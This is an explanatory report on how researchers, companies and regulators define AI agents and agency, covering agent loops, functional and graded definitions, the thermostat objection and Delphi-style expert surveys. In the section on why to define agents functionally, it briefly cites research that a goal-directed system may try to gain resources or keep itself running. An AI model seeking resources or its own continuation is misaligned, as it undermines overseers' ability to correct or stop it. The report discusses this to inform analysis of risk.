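# What counts as an AI agent: definitions of agency, and where experts agree and disagree

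## What an AI agent is and how expert opinion is measured

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that takes actions in an environment toward a goal. The environment can be the files on a computer, a web browser, a company's customer records or a room that a robot moves through. Most products that companies now sell as agents contain a large language model (LLM), a program trained on a huge body of text to produce text in reply to a prompt. Extra software turns the model's output into actions, such as changing a file, sending a message or issuing a refund.

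People who study and build these systems disagree about what more a system needs before it counts as an agent. Some require planning over many steps, some require learning from experience, and some require beliefs and intentions. "Agency" means whatever makes something an agent, so its definition varies with these views. "Autonomy", which appears in most definitions, means the capacity to act without direct human involvement. Bent (2025) argues in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* that this disagreement makes research on agents hard to evaluate and reproduce, because each test relies on its creators' own idea of an agent, and that lawmakers may end up basing rules on obsolete definitions.

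### A coding agent at work

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains its coding agent, Claude Code, with the example of a user who types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". The file auth.ts holds part of a program, and the tests check whether the code does what it should. The user does not say what is wrong or where to look.

On its own, the model can only produce text, so it first writes a request to run the tests. The software around the model runs them and returns the result as new text, which shows that three tests failed. The model then requests two files, the code and the tests. After the software adds their contents to the model's input, the model requests a change to auth.ts and another test run, and all three tests pass. In its fourth reply, the model writes to the user that the bug is fixed and makes no further request. The software treats a reply without a request as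 the end of the task.

Engineers call the things that a model can request "tools". They call the software that runs the tools and keeps the record a "scaffold" or "harness", and the whole cycle the "agent loop". Nobody wrote down the order of steps in this example beforehand. If the first edit had failed, the new error message would have gone back into the model's input, and the model would probably have requested a different edit.

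Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes nearly the same cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The cycle repeats until the model produces a final message instead of requesting a tool. The record grows with every pass, but a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the scaffold replaces the older part with a summary when space runs short. Anthropic warns its users that instructions from early in a session can get lost this way. Bolin uses "agent" for the harness that calls the model, whereas Anthropic generally uses it for a system in which the model directs the work.

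A user can interrupt the loop, and a programmer can cap the number of passes or the money spent. A cap of two passes would have stopped the example before the edit. With no cap, an open-ended instruction such as "improve this codebase" can keep the loop running for a long time. People also decide which requests the software may carry out. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* lists a manual mode, in which the software asks the user before file edits and commands, and an automatic mode, in which a separate classifier reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones without asking the user. Because the same model can run in either mode, an agent's autonomy depends partly on a setting, which fits poorly with any definition that treats autonomy as a fixed property of the system.

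### Chatbots and workflows

Given the same request, a plain chatbot could explain how to repair the tests, or write corrected code if the user pasted in the file, but the user would have to make the change. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a catalogue of 30 widely used agents, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out that chatbots often cause harm through a person who acts on their output, for instance by running malicious code that a model wrote, while an agent can break into a website directly. A chat application can still be an agent. Twelve of the 30 systems in the catalogue are chat applications whose models have extensive access to tools.

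In a workflow, a programmer fixes the steps in advance and language models carry out some of them. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers from December 2024, gives the example of a program in which one call to a model writes marketing copy and the next always translates it. Anthropic reserves "agent" for systems in which the model directs its own process and use of tools, and groups workflows and agents together as "agentic systems". It advises developers to use agents when they cannot predict how many steps a task will take, and warns that agents cost more and their errors can compound.

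Other companies define agents differently. Bent quotes the software company LangChain, which applies the word to any system where a language model determines the "control flow", the order in which the parts of a program run. Suppose a model in a customer service program sorts incoming messages into refund requests, technical problems and general questions, and the program then handles each type with a fixed series of steps. LangChain's definition makes this program an agent because the model's output decides which part runs next, but Anthropic classes the design as a workflow. In *Building effective agents*, a blog entry about Anthropic's guide, Willison complained that most people who use the word seem to assume everyone else shares their definition.

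### Where the word came from

"Agent" comes from the Latin *agere*, to do or to drive. In *Validity Is What You Need*, Benthall and Clark (2025) distinguish this broad sense from a narrower one in law and economics, where an agent is a person who acts on behalf of a principal. The coding agent seems to fit both senses, since it changes files and does so for a user. Whether a court would treat it as anyone's agent is a separate question.

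Bent traces the term "agent" in computer science to a 1973 paper by Carl Hewitt and two co-authors, and finds that its use grew rapidly in the 1990s. Wooldridge and Jennings surveyed the field in *Intelligent agents* (1995), when one consultancy was forecasting an agent industry worth $3.5 billion by 2000. They reported Hewitt's remark that the question "what is an agent?" was embarrassing for his field in the same way that "what is intelligence?" was for mainstream AI. They thought disagreement over terminology hardly mattered if people were building useful things, but they feared that "agent" might become a "noise" term, so they distinguished two ways of using it.

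Under what they called the weak notion, an agent is a computer system with four properties:

- autonomy: it operates without direct human intervention and has some control over its actions and internal state;
- social ability: it communicates with other agents, and possibly with people;
- reactivity: it perceives its environment and responds in good time to changes there;
- pro-activeness: it takes the initiative in pursuit of goals, and does more than respond.

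One of their examples was the "softbot", a program that acted by issuing commands to a computer's operating system, such as one to compress a file, and sensed its surroundings by issuing other commands that returned information. Claude Code, which came some thirty years later, closely matches this description. It fits the last property least well, because a coding agent works toward a goal through several steps but, in the example above, starts only when somebody supplies the goal.

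The strong notion keeps the four properties and also requires that researchers either build the system, or think of it, in terms that people normally apply to humans, such as knowledge, belief, intention and obligation. Many systems qualify if thinking of them this way is enough. Wooldridge and Jennings quoted the computer scientist Yoav Shoham, who pointed out that one can coherently describe a light switch as a cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes that we want it to. This description doesn't help us, because we already have a simpler, mechanical one. Wooldridge and Jennings concluded that describing a system in terms of beliefs and desires is justified when that is the simplest consistent description available. Whether a system qualifies therefore depends partly on how well its observers understand it.

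According to Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, AI researchers inherited the weak notion, mainly its autonomy and goal-directedness, and dropped the strong one. Language models then made the word "agent" popular again. Researchers first used the models for planning or language understanding inside other kinds of agent, but soon they used "agent" to mean the model combined with its tools. Staufer and colleagues found that more than twice as many papers mentioned "AI agent" or "agentic AI" in 2025 as in 2020 to 2024 combined. Sellers also took up the word, and the fear that it would become a noise term looks well founded. In Tech Brew's *What is an AI agent?*, a news article from February 2025, the software executive Don Schuerman complained that people were putting the name on "anything that's got an LLM somewhere inside it". His own company had used it for two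 decades, usually for programs that ran unattended in the background.

### Four ways to find out what experts think

Claims about expert opinion on AI agents are based on one-off surveys, essay collections, reviews of published definitions and Delphi studies, and these sources support quite different conclusions.

In a one-off survey, researchers ask many people the same questions once and count the answers. The consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,993 companies in June and July 2025, and Staufer and colleagues report that 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with AI agents. A figure like that leaves out respondents' reasons, and it is hard to interpret if the question is unclear. One manager might count a chatbot with a search tool as an agent while another counts only software that works unattended, and the 62% would then combine answers based on different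 definitions.

A collection of essays by invited experts can show the reasoning that such a survey misses. Each author has room to set out premises, answer objections and say what would change their mind, so a reader can often find the precise step at which two specialists disagree. But the collection can't be used to measure how common each view is, because an editor chose the authors. If six out of ten are sceptics, that may reflect whom the editor knows.

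Reviews of definitions study published texts. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, published one as a working paper, *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026). The paper identifies the features that existing definitions of AI agents and agentic AI cite most often, and maps them onto the OECD's own definition of an AI system. This method shows how people who write definitions use the terms, but a feature that is cited often is not necessarily essential. Writers also borrow definitions from one another. Bent describes an advocacy group that took part of its definition from OpenAI, after which writers on public policy cited the group's version, so a careless reviewer would count one idea three times.

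### The Delphi method

A Delphi study surveys a panel in several rounds, and the panel members see one another's answers without learning who gave them. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the method starting in the 1950s. In *The Delphi Method*, Dalkey (1969) wrote that it deals with questions between knowledge and speculation, where there is some basis for belief but not enough to settle the question.

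Each expert first fills in a questionnaire alone. The organisers then send back a summary of everyone's answers, often with the reasons, and each expert may revise their answers or keep them. After the final round, the organisers report a statistical result, such as the median answer. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes an early version in which the organisers invited experts whose answers lay outside the middle half to defend or reconsider them.

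The anonymity is meant to avoid problems that arise in committees. Dalkey noted that the person who talks most sways the group, although talking a lot has very little to do with knowledge. Much of the discussion serves the participants' own interests, and members bend toward the majority. With names removed, a junior researcher's argument looks the same as a famous professor's. The repetition lets experts use a fact that only one of them knew and correct answers based on misreading the question.

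*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is a large recent example. The researchers recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds, held between September and November 2025. Between rounds, the panel received histograms of the ratings, the raw comments and summaries of those comments. For some of the ratings, the researchers counted agreement as consensus only above a numerical threshold. The comments revealed a problem that the ratings alone would have hidden: panel members had understood the questions about "AI welfare", meaning harm to AI systems themselves, in different ways, and the researchers left those ratings out of the main figures.

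There is modest evidence, from students answering factual questions, that the procedure improves answers. In 1968 Dalkey and colleagues at RAND gave students about 350 almanac-type questions whose answers the experimenters knew, and collected some 13,000 responses. More often than not, anonymous feedback made a group's estimate more accurate and face-to-face discussion made it less accurate.

Pooling also has a limit that no procedure removes. Dalkey observed that a group holds at least as much information as any one member, but also at least as much misinformation. Suppose five experts estimate a quantity at 10, 20, 30, 40 and 100, and the true figure is 200. The median, 30, is closer to the truth than two of the estimates but still far too low. If the experts then see each other's estimates and revise them to 25, 28, 30, 32 and 40, they agree much more closely, but the most accurate expert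 has moved from 100 to 40, further from the truth.

Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, reported that opinions usually converge over the rounds, mostly between the first and the second. In the student experiments, how much people changed their answers depended on both their distance from the group's median and their distance from the true answer. Separating these two influences requires knowing the true answer, so someone who asks about the risks of AI over the next five years can't yet tell how much each contributed to any convergence.

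Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, also published by RAND, judged the conventional Delphi method unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and wanted more rigorous questionnaires to replace it. Others object that the method forces consensus. In response to that objection, *Exploring perceived barriers, drivers, impacts and the need for evaluation*, a study of public involvement in health and social care research, gave up consensus as an aim and looked for areas of conflict as well as agreement.

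The choice of panel matters too, because feedback cannot correct a bias that all the members share. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than other experts do. They also separate disagreements about facts, which better evidence could in principle settle, from disagreements about values, such as who ought to bear responsibility for a harm. Disagreement about the meaning of "agent" doesn't fit neatly into either category. If a panel agreed that a thermostat is not an agent, it would have agreed on how to use the word, and no later observation of thermostats could prove the panel right or wrong.

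## The view that an agent is any system that acts toward a goal

Some definitions of an agent are based only on what a system does. A system is an agent if it takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them to pursue a goal, whether or not it has a mind. This functional view includes coding agents, robot vacuum cleaners and bacteria. Most versions also include thermostats, and critics think a concept this broad no longer distinguishes anything.

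### Sensors, actuators and agendas

The best-known version comes from *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig first published in 1995. Russell and Norvig define an agent as anything we can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. A robot has cameras for sensors and motors for actuators. A program perceives keystrokes, file contents and network data, and acts by writing files, sending data or displaying output on a screen.

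Russell and Norvig describe an agent's behaviour with a function that assigns an action to every possible history of perceptions. Their example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. It perceives which square it is on and whether that square is dirty. One simple function has it suck if the square is dirty and otherwise move to the other square. In principle, an observer could write out the whole function as a table without opening the machine, by trying each history on it and recording its response.

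They bring in the goal when they ask how well an agent behaves. A designer chooses a performance measure, which scores the states of the environment that the agent's actions bring about, for instance by giving one point for each clean square at each moment. A rational agent takes the action with the highest expected score, given its perceptions so far and any knowledge built into it. The designer has to choose the measure carefully, because a machine that earns points for the amount of dirt it picks up could score well by dumping the dirt back on the floor and cleaning it up again.

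Franklin and Graesser (1996) objected in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* that the textbook definition covers every computer program if receiving input counts as sensing and producing output counts as acting. After comparing ten rival definitions, they defined an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses and acts on that environment over time in pursuit of its own agenda, and so affects what it senses later. That agenda can be a goal that a designer built in.

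A payroll program doesn't meet this definition because its output doesn't normally change what it reads next, and because it runs once and then waits until somebody calls it again. For the same reasons, a spell checker that a writer runs on a finished text is usually not an agent, but one that corrects words as the writer types might be. Claude Code meets the definition while it is working on a task, since each edit to a file can change the result of the next test. Franklin and Graesser wrote that a software agent, once started, typically runs "until it decides not to", which also describes a loop that ends when the model stops requesting tools. Claude Code is inactive between tasks, as the payroll program is between runs.

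### Why define agents this way

An investigator can apply these definitions without first settling what a belief or an intention is. To check whether a product meets Franklin and Graesser's conditions, the investigator can read the record of its commands and their results, without having to trust the maker's claims about how the product "thinks". The definitions also don't depend on any one technology. Franklin and Graesser wrote long before the first large language model, but their conditions still apply to a language model with tools.

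This broad definition is useful to people who worry about harm because it includes systems that cause damage without understanding what they do. Franklin and Graesser's classification of software agents, for example, includes computer viruses. A virus can erase a disk, but a definition that required understanding would leave it out. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) gives another reason to look for goal-directed behaviour: a system that competently pursues a goal may do so in harmful ways in situations its designers didn't foresee. It may also try to gain resources or keep itself running, because these help with almost any goal. Counting too many systems as agents causes few problems if people then sort them by what they can do. A regulator could accept that a thermostat is an agent without placing any requirements on its maker.

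### What the OECD counted

The main evidence that written definitions are converging is the OECD review of 13 February 2026, number 56 in the organisation's series of AI papers. Its authors, Luis Aranda and Kasumi Sugimoto, began with the OECD definition of an AI system: a machine-based system that, for explicit or implicit objectives, infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. The outputs may be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, and systems differ in their autonomy and adaptiveness. The review took seven elements from this definition and looked for them in 18 sources that define AI agents. PPC Land, a trade publication on digital advertising, reports these results:

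| Element | How often it appears in definitions of AI agents |
|---|---|
| Objectives | 18 of 18 sources |
| Outputs, typically actions | 18 of 18 sources |
| Autonomy | in most definitions |
| Influence on the environment | frequently, but not universally |
| Adaptiveness | frequently, but not universally |
| Inference | frequently, though often only by implication |
| Data and input | 4 of 18 sources |

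The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, a summary of the review, defines an AI agent as a system that perceives its environment and acts on it with a degree of autonomy. The agent pursues specific goals, using tools where needed, and adjusts when its inputs or circumstances change. In the summary, "agentic AI" usually means several such agents working together.

The two elements with perfect scores, objectives and outputs, are also part of the OECD's definition of any AI system, so they don't distinguish an agent from a spam filter. The difference must come from the kind of output, which for agents is typically an action, and from the degree of autonomy. The review's seven elements don't include planning, memory or tools, so the tally can't show whether the sources agree about them, even though tools appear in the OECD's own definition.

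Data and input scored low, even though perceiving is half of Russell and Norvig's definition. PPC Land suggests that writers take the handling of data for granted. That is plausible, since a system with no input could hardly adjust its actions to its surroundings. Writers may therefore all consider input necessary, even though few mention it.

The 18 sources are also unlikely to be independent. PPC Land lists Russell and Norvig's work among the foundations of the OECD paper and names Russell as a contributor to it. Darous (2026), in *Agentic AI*, an article for France's data protection authority, says the review contains around ten different definitions, so some of the sources may share one. The tally counts texts, so it doesn't show how many of the more than 190 experts who attended a workshop on the paper in November 2025 agreed with those texts.

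### Autonomy without agency

The review also distinguishes autonomy from agency, two words that sellers of AI products often use interchangeably. According to PPC Land, the review uses autonomy in its usual sense of acting without direct human involvement, and divides it into four levels based on the human's role in each action. It defines agency as the capacity to set goals independently, reason over the long term and adapt strategically. A thermostat or a basic self-driving car has autonomy but no agency, because it can run by itself but can't reason about its goals.

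This means a system can be an AI agent without having agency, because the OECD's definition of an AI agent requires a degree of autonomy and specific goals, which a user may supply, but not independent goal formulation. Claude Code comes close to this when it repairs the tests in auth.ts, since it works out the steps itself but takes the goal from the user. Anyone who uses "agency" to mean whatever makes something an agent will find this contradictory. The OECD's "agency" seems to describe an unusually independent agent, and the functional view doesn't require that much independence.

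### The thermostat objection

A simple thermostat measures a room's temperature, compares it with a setting and switches the heater on or off. It runs for years, and the heat it turns on changes its later readings. Franklin and Graesser wrote that a thermostat satisfies all their requirements for an agent, "as does a bacterium".

*A Matter of Time* (2026) argues that if we ascribe agency wherever an observer can pick out a state that a system tends toward, the concept can't distinguish between a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell. All four can show stable or recurrent behaviour, but the norms behind it have different origins. For example, a person chose the thermostat's setting, whereas a cell's activity keeps the cell alive.

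Franklin and Graesser accepted this result as a risk that any definition runs in extreme cases. They agreed that their class of agents was too large to be useful, and proposed dividing it by properties such as learning, mobility or communication, so that a researcher could speak of "mobile, learning agents". This doesn't resolve a conflict with their own table of properties, which lists goal-orientation as a property of every agent and explains it as doing more than responding to the environment. Responding to the environment seems to be all that a thermostat does.

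Russell and Norvig reply that the notion of an agent is "a tool for analyzing systems" and was never meant to divide the world into agents and everything else. We could view a pocket calculator as an agent that displays 4 after perceiving "2 + 2 =", but doing so wouldn't help us understand it better. An engineer can accept this answer, but it is less helpful to a lawmaker, who has to say which products a rule covers.

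*Agents and Devices* (2018) makes usefulness more precise by comparing two descriptions of the same behaviour, one as a mechanism and one as the pursuit of a goal. Newton's physics predicts the curve of a falling stone, while "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain the curve's shape. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game go, is simpler to describe by its goal. "It wants to win at go" is very short, while a mechanical description of its policy network, the part that proposes moves, would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers. The thermostat falls between them because its two descriptions, "if the room is too cold, heat it" and "keep the room near the setting", are about equally simple.

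Kenton and colleagues object that this method considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe behaves exactly as if it aimed to reduce the flow of water, so the method may wrongly classify it as an agent. The method also works poorly for a system that makes a single yes-or-no choice, because the system's behaviour can already be described so briefly that mentioning a goal can't shorten the description.

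### Whether outside observation is enough

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) use the thermostat to challenge the claim that we can measure agency without making prior choices. They take four conditions from earlier work in philosophy: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour to reach that goal. An observer must make a choice before checking each condition. With a coding agent, for example, the observer could draw the boundary around the model alone, which only produces text, or around the model and its scaffold, which together change files.

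This definition is hard to apply because some goal can be found to fit any behaviour. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees fits the goal "set the temperature to 20 degrees", and a rock fits the goal of rolling downhill. The same problem arises mathematically in inverse reinforcement learning, where researchers try to infer from a system's behaviour what reward it is pursuing. A reward of zero for every outcome is consistent with any behaviour, because no other action would have earned more. Researchers therefore have to add a principle, such as a preference for simple explanations, before they can infer goals from behaviour.

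Looking inside a system may not settle whether it is goal-directed. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that neither behavioural tests nor attempts to find goals in a model's internal states can measure goal-directedness objectively.

Abel and colleagues call the observer's choices a reference frame and consider them arbitrary. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a mathematical definition of frames to later work. If they are right, the functional view is less appealing but still usable. Two investigators who agree on where the system ends, which goal to test for and what counts as adapting can still check the rest from outside and should reach the same answer. Russell and Norvig's definition already leaves room for the observer's choices, since it covers whatever we "can view" as perceiving and acting.

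### Stricter requirements

Many writers keep the functional approach and add a condition that the thermostat fails. The simplest condition is tool use. It excludes a thermostat, which has one switch wired to it and never selects among tools, and a chatbot that can only answer. But it also excludes a virus that only copies itself and erases files, although the virus acts on its environment directly. The OECD's phrase "using tools as needed" is less strict, because a system that needs no tools might still qualify. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) drops the condition and calls any component that takes a prompt and returns a response an agent. This definition still excludes thermostats, which take no prompts, but it counts each call to a model in Anthropic's marketing workflow as an agent, including the one that only translates.

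Darous quotes a definition from Spain's data protection authority that requires an agent to use a language model. This excludes thermostats, robot vacuum cleaners, the softbots of the 1990s and Shakey, a 1960s machine that many regard as the first autonomous robot. If another technology replaces language models, the definition will also exclude systems built on that.

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that adapts, in the strict sense that it would change how it acts if its actions affected the world differently. Their example is a mouse that starts on the middle of three squares and can go left or right to look for cheese. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 ×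 0.1 = 0.70, and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. If the ice got worse and the mouse slipped three times out of four, these chances would swap, and a mouse that had learned about the ice would choose left.

A thermostat fails the equivalent test. If somebody alters the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on whenever the room is cold. Its designers would probably have built it differently if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. They treat most programs trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, in the same way. The training process is an agent, but the finished program generally isn't, because its behaviour no longer adapts. This exclusion matters because a finished program can do harm long after its training has ended. Language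 models also stop changing after training, but a coding agent built on one can read an error message showing that a command now works differently and try something else, so it would probably pass.

Under a looser requirement, that the system learn from experience, some thermostats would still qualify, such as one that learned when a household gets up. Even without learning, as *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) points out, modern thermostats use algorithms that predict how to reach the set temperature, and the more complex ones would count as agents under some accounts of agency.

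The most demanding conditions concern goals and judgement. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) excludes the thermostat because a thermostat only compares a reading with its setting and never assesses whether a change is significant. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy* requires internal processes for evaluating alternatives, and associates greater agency with actions that come from internal drivers rather than rigid external goals. If an agent had to set its own open-ended goals, the virus would again not qualify, and neither would Claude Code when a user tells it which tests to fix.

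These conditions are also hard to check from outside. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy* argues that behaviour alone is inadequate for determining agency, giving the example of a card player who loses with a bad hand despite making the better decisions. Anyone who accepts this argument has largely given up the functional view, because the view's main attraction was that an observer could apply it without looking inside the system.

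### The same words with different meanings

The definitions in the OECD review share much of their vocabulary, but the same word can have different meanings. Under the OECD's definition of autonomy, a coding agent has little in manual mode, where the user approves every edit and command, and would have much more in automatic mode. For Russell and Norvig, an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge instead of its own perceptions. A coding agent learns as much from an error message in either mode, so by their definition switching modes need not change its autonomy.

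Their example of an agent with too little autonomy is the female sphex wasp. She drags a caterpillar to her burrow, goes in to check the burrow, and then comes out to pull the caterpillar inside. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches during the check, the wasp drags it back and checks the burrow again, even after dozens of repetitions. No human directs her, but she can't learn that her inborn plan is failing.

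The term "adaptation" is no clearer. A thermostat that turns on the heater when the room cools has, in one sense, adapted to a changing input, which is close to the OECD's wording. But it hasn't adapted in Kenton and colleagues' sense, or in Franklin and Graesser's, which requires a system to change its behaviour because of previous experience. Abel and colleagues trace this problem to a 1963 paper by Lotfi Zadeh, who held that every system is adaptive with respect to something and that the question is what it adapts to. Benthall and Clark also warn that the usual criteria of agency "are not as precise as they may look".

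People who agree on the wording of a definition can also disagree about which systems it covers. Guidance from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, describes an agent in computing as software or a system that carries out tasks with varying levels of sophistication and automation, and gives automatic stock ordering as an example. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, defines agents in similarly broad terms, as single systems that can perform certain tasks autonomously. Darous points out that the Supervisor's definition never mentions language models, but that every example given with it depends on one.

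## The view that agency is a matter of degree

Whether a thermostat is an agent matters less if agency comes in degrees. Researchers who take this view ask how much of an agent a system is, and in what respect. They can put a thermostat near the bottom of a scale and a coding agent higher up without agreeing on where agents begin. Bent quotes the AI researcher Andrew Ng on the "gray zone" that makes this view attractive. Many products fall between a model prompted once, which clearly isn't an agent, and a system that plans, uses tools and works through many steps, which clearly is.

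### Characteristics that raise agency

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, set the pattern for much of the later work. They wanted to anticipate harms from systems that few people were using yet, and they chose not to treat agency as something a system either has or lacks. They named four characteristics that raise a system's agency, especially in combination:

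- underspecification: how far the system can reach a goal when nobody has specified how to reach it;
- directness of impact: how far its actions affect the world without a human in between;
- goal-directedness: how far it acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a quantifiable objective;
- long-term planning: how far its decisions depend on one another over time, or its predictions reach far ahead.

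Their example is a literature review. With a search engine, a person types the queries, reads the papers, follows up the references and writes the notes. A more agentic system needs only the topic and does the searching itself. WebGPT, an early language model that browsed the web, could do this to some extent. Underspecification rises because the user gives a vaguer instruction, and directness of impact rises because the user no longer picks the relevant papers.

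Chan and colleagues left autonomy off the list because they thought the word mixed several of these characteristics, though it comes closest to directness of impact. They described many factory robots as highly autonomous but without agency, since the robots work for long periods without an operator yet affect only the product they are making. This fits poorly with their refusal to set a threshold for agency, because a robot that acts directly and pursues a clear objective ought to have at least a little agency on their account.

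### Four scales

A list of characteristics can settle easy comparisons, such as the one between the search engine and WebGPT, but it has no levels. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adds them. It compares seven definitions from computer science and arrives at four dimensions. Autonomy has its usual sense, and its levels come from a scale that engineers use for automated driving. Efficacy is the ability to perceive and affect an environment. Goal complexity is how difficult and many-sided a goal the system can pursue, and generality is the range of tasks it can handle.

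| Level | Autonomy (A) | Efficacy (E) | Goal complexity (GC) | Generality (G) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as its principal dictates | Observes only | No goal | No task in any domain |
| 1 | One automated task, with direct oversight of the rest | Constrained impact in a simulated environment | One goal, pursued directly | One task |
| 2 | A range of tasks, with a person ready to take over | Constrained in a mediated environment, or intermediate in a simulated one | One goal, through a more complex sequence of actions | A set of closely related tasks |
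| 3 | Most tasks, with human input on critical decisions | Constrained in a physical environment, intermediate in a mediated one, or comprehensive in a simulated one | A complex goal split into subgoals, pursued fairly directly | Several domains that need different abilities |
| 4 | All tasks in certain circumstances, with oversight outside them | Intermediate in a physical environment, or comprehensive in a mediated one | Many subgoals that the system must balance and put in order | Most domains of human cognitive work |
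| 5 | All tasks without oversight | Comprehensive in a physical environment | Goals of its own making, without limit, and vague objectives | All human cognitive tasks |

Efficacy combines judgements of how much the system can change its environment and how much that environment matters to people. A simulated environment has strict boundaries, and its operators can often reset it. In a mediated environment, the system affects the real world only through people, as when a doctor reviews a diagnosis that a program suggested. In a physical environment, it acts on material objects directly. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat the resulting levels as rough guides. They suggest that researchers could eventually measure efficacy with "empowerment", a mathematical measure of how far an agent's actions can influence what it later senses. A system that can only observe would score close to zero.

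A system's levels on the four scales make up its "agentic profile". AlphaGo, the go program, chooses its moves without human oversight, though people start and end the games (A.3). It affects nothing beyond a simulated board (E.1), pursues one goal through a complex sequence of moves (GC.2), and can only play go (G.1).

A system's level of goal complexity depends heavily on how complexity is measured. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer several measures, including the length of the shortest description of a goal and the computing resources needed to reach it. "Win at go" is a very short description, but winning takes an enormous amount of computation, so AlphaGo would rank near the bottom on the first measure and near the top on the second.

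### A thermostat, a chatbot, a coding agent and a driverless car

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel drew profiles for ChatGPT-3.5 without tools, used here as the plain chatbot, and for a Waymo driverless car. They didn't profile a thermostat or a dedicated coding agent, so the levels for those two are this report's own, based on the paper's definitions.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality | Who placed it |
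|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple thermostat | A.1 | E.3 | GC.1 | G.1 | The present writer |
| Plain chatbot (ChatGPT-3.5) | A.2 | E.2 | GC.3 | G.3 | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel |
| Coding agent (Claude Code in automatic mode) | A.3 | E.3 | GC.4 | G.3 | The present writer |
| Driverless car (Waymo) | A.4 | E.4 | GC.4 | G.2 | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel |

A **thermostat** fits A.1 best because it performs one automated task. The wording of A.5, "all tasks without oversight", would also fit, since switching the heater is all it does and it runs unattended for years, but the scale is clearly meant to climb from one task to many. The thermostat's efficacy is E.3 because it acts on a physical room with no human in between, though its effect is small and temporary. It has one simple goal and one skill.

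**Chatbot.** ChatGPT-3.5 writes its replies unaided but needs a person to start the exchange and check the output. It affects the world only through what its readers do. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel gave it GC.3 because it responded sensibly to complicated requests. That seems generous, since GC.3 requires breaking a goal into subgoals, and they say it lacked the reasoning to do this for sufficiently complex goals. Its generality comes from handling tasks as different as translation and advice.

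In automatic mode, a **coding agent** carries out long sequences of actions without direct supervision, the reason Kasirzadeh and Gabriel gave for placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools at A.3. In manual mode, A.2 fits better because the user has to stay engaged. Repairing auth.ts needed only a few subgoals in a fairly obvious order, which matches GC.3. But the levels describe what a system can do, and coding agents can also work through long jobs with interdependent parts. On generality, Staufer and colleagues point out that Claude Code can perform general-purpose tasks through code. They classed GitHub Copilot as a coding-only tool, and such a tool would probably get G.2.

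Efficacy is the hardest to place, because a company's files don't fit any of the three kinds of environment. They aren't a simulation, since deleted customer records may be gone for good. They aren't a mediated environment in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's sense, since no human carries out the agent's commands, and they aren't material objects either. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet E.3, reasoning that it acted mainly in a mediated environment but could also act more directly through software. The coding agent gets the same level here for consistency. With access to a live payment system, it could do far more damage than a thermostat at the same level.

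A **driverless car** drives without human control and requests remote help only in unusual cases. Its effects on traffic are physical and hard to undo. It has to balance safety, speed and comfort while following a route and obeying traffic rules, but it can only drive.

These profiles show differences that a yes-or-no answer to "is it an agent?" would leave out. For example, the car is more autonomous than the coding agent but less general. The profiles also give the thermostat more efficacy than the chatbot, which few people would accept, since a chatbot can influence millions of readers and a thermostat only warms a room. The thermostat rates higher because physical environments get extra weight, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that the weights may need adjusting for particular uses.

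### A minimum plus degrees

The four scales still contain a yes-or-no test. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel hold that a system is not an agent if it has no goal or cannot influence an environment. Bent sets a stricter, explicit minimum. An agent must have a measurable and lasting effect on its environment, pursue goals through multi-step planning and adapt those goals to circumstances, and keep a representation of its surroundings between interactions. Bent grades only the systems that meet all three requirements, rating each as threshold, intermediate or advanced on five dimensions. These are environmental interaction, goal-directed behaviour, temporal coherence (consistent operation over time through memory), learning and adaptation, and autonomy.

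Bent does not count a simple thermostat as an agent, because it does not plan, or simple chatbots, because they lack meaningful impact and a persistent state. A language model with tools may count, depending on its design. A standard robot vacuum cleaner does count. Bent rates it intermediate for autonomy, because it handles basic errors, and for temporal coherence, because it stores a map and a cleaning history. It only just meets the threshold for interaction and goals.

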